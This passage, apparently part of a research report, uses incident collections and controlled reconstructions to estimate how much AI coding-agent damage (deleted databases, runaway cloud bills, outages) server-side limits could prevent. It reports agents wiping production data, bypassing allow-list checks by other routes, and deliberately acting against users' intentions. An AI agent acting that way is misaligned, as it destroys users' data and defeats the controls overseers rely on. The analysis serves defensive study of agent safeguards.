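If a loss on a server does *w* times as much damage as a local one, and local losses are twice as common, as on Adversa's list, servers account for *w*/(*w* + 2) of the total damage. That is 60% for *w* = 3 and 83% for *w* = 10. With *w* = 10, the limits would stop about 17% of the damage at the badly configured company and about 71% at the well-configured one.

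These figures assume that the other three conditions are equally likely to hold in expensive and cheap incidents, which is doubtful. A large company's main database is more likely to have deletion protection than a test project, but it is also more likely to have many administrators.

The result reverses if we count only data that was never recovered. All the permanent losses on Adversa's list were local, because the three server cases ended in recovery. One was a Mac user's family photos, which couldn't be recovered because the drive had already cleared the deleted space.

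A larger study, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files on users' machines, including 207 with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. In 40% of the reports that showed whether the user could recover, the user could not recover everything. Users recovered with substantial effort in another 29% and easily in 31%.

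In the same study, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, excluding those whose awareness was unknown. If that also holds for data on servers, an undo window of a few days would be long enough for most losses. But people who never notice a loss don't report it, so the true figure is probably below 83%.

### Cyera's collection

Lists of nine or fifteen cases are small, but the larger collections contain less detail about each case. For one of these, Halamish and Tokarev at Cyera gathered 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 and counted 344 verified cases of damage by agents in business settings, 188 of which involved no outside attacker. Deletion or destruction of code accounts for 65.

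A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, cleaned and sorted the records, and the researchers then reviewed the results by hand. They don't report how often they overruled it. The published categories also don't match the totals:

| Category | Cases | Could a server-side limit reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak access control, bypassed guardrails and extra privileges | 59 | Sometimes, though many of these cases caused no clear damage |
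| Exposed data and secrets | 22 | Rarely |
| Money lost or wasted | 19 | Often for runaway bills, rarely for bad trades |
| Deletion and destroyed code | 65 | Yes for databases and cloud resources, no for local files |
| Disrupted services and physical systems | 30 | Yes for cloud outages, no for stalled robotaxis |
| Silent errors in data | 23 | Rarely |

The six categories add up to 218, not 344 or 188, and the page has no explanation for the difference. Deletions are therefore 19% of 344, 30% of 218 or 35% of 188, depending on which total is used.

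Money, deletion and disruption are the categories where a server-side limit could realistically have applied, and they contain 114 of the 218 cases, or 52%. The share these limits could have affected must be lower, because each category also includes cases that no such limit could affect. If a third of the deletions passed through a server, as on Adversa's list, that would be about 22 cases, or 10% of the 218. Some of the cloud outages and runaway bills would add to that.

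Cyera's summaries of individual cases contain errors, so the counts are more useful for showing the mix of harms than for calculating a precise share.

### Bug reports from developers

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) examined 16,586 issues that users filed on GitHub against 13 AI coding tools and models, including Claude Code. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures. The reviewers rated 326 of them high or critical severity. They found data loss in 170 and destructive operations in 134, and one issue could count under both.

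The published counts don't separate local files from data on servers, so they can't be used to estimate the first probability. They do include a kind of harm missing from Adversa's list. In one case, a developer asked Claude Code to set up Azure resources for a test dataset of about 35 MB. The agent chose a business-grade database at $375 a month. The developer noticed six months later, when the bill had reached $2,400 instead of about $30.

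Azure accepted the request because it was valid. But Azure Policy can check a resource's settings at creation, so a company could have used it to refuse expensive database tiers in its test accounts. This harm would meet the first and third conditions with a rule unrelated to deletion.

### Rerunning the incidents

A controlled comparison can show what would have happened with a limit in place, but incident reports can't. The closest such comparison is *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 108 offline reconstructions from 253 reports and ran agents on five current models through them. Nearly every reconstruction has a matched control that differs only in the cause given in the report.

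In the Replit reconstruction, running the project's tests wipes the production database. The agents wiped the production records in about half of the sessions. In the control, the tests use a temporary database, and all 15 sessions left the production records intact. This is good evidence for separating the databases, as Replit did afterwards, at least for this kind of mistake.

Wang and colleagues also tested defences taken from the incident reports or vendors' fixes. One group, which they call tool-layer checks, includes lists of allowed actions, credentials with narrow permissions, and spending caps. Across the five models, harm occurred in 26 of 730 sessions with these checks, or 3.6%. Without any defence, the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, though that range covers all 108 reconstructions, only 62 of which had a defended version.

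Only some of these checks are server-side limits. A server can enforce a credential's permissions, but a list of allowed commands usually runs in the agent's own software. The 3.6% therefore covers more than server-side limits.

In the next test, the harmful action took a form that the check might miss, such as moving protected data to a path that wasn't on the list. Harm rose to 98 of 352 sessions (28%). This matters for the third condition because a limit that blocks one route loses much of its value when the same damage is possible by another.

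Two other defences did better. No harm occurred in the 141 sessions with data-flow tracking, which follows where the data in an action came from, or in the 135 sessions where a person was asked to confirm actions. But a program played the person and approved only what the task required, so it was more careful than many real reviewers. The confirmations also got in the way of work. With GPT-5.6-luna, the smallest OpenAI model in the test, agents finished the task in 7 of 27 sessions, compared with 94 of 234 without a defence.

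The cloud versions of the Kiro and Terraform deletions caused no harm in any run, so they couldn't show whether a limit would have helped. The public reports describe the destructive command but include little about the session that led to it.

### The call that nobody reports

All of these collections consist almost entirely of cases in which the limits were missing or failed, because when a limit blocks a deletion, nobody writes a blog post or files a bug report. This bias matters more here than for most questions about agents.

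Suppose, as an invented example, that agents make 180 destructive attempts in a year, 80 on local files and 100 on servers. All the local attempts succeed, and limits block 60 of the server attempts. The public record then has 120 losses, of which 40, or a third, happened on a server. That is the same share as in Adversa's list, but 56% of the attempts were on servers, and the limits stopped a third of all attempts.

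The 7% and 29% figures therefore describe how much of the recorded kind of damage better limits might prevent. They exclude damage that existing limits already prevent, and no public dataset can show how much that is.

Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has a field for whether a safeguard existed and whether it held. But in *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) found that the sources for 390 of the 487 records (80%) didn't mention the outcome of any control, and they note that "controls that hold are seldom reported". They left control outcomes out of their analysis for that reason.

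The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which harmed someone, but its creators warn against treating the counts as failure rates. The largest share of the records comes from one research website, so the totals partly reflect who publishes.

Other biases push in different directions. Developers can describe a wiped laptop on Reddit the same evening, while a company that loses customer data may keep quiet on its lawyers' advice. Halamish and Tokarev also think companies under-report exposed data and excessive permissions, which often cause no visible damage. Both biases would make losses on servers look rarer than they are. But the press is more likely to cover a deleted production database than a deleted folder.

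Reports can also exaggerate damage that a limit undid. The AI Incident Database entry for Replit mentions "significant data loss", although the rollback restored the data. Anyone counting losses from that entry would miss the clearest example on the list of a recovery function working.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by contrast, may leave out the most severe cases. METR, which evaluates AI models, collected 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, mostly from its own tests and from system cards. It can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies never caught or never disclosed.

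Cloud providers can log the requests they deny, so a company could count how often a limit on deletion blocks requests made with its agents' credentials. None of these collections includes such logs.
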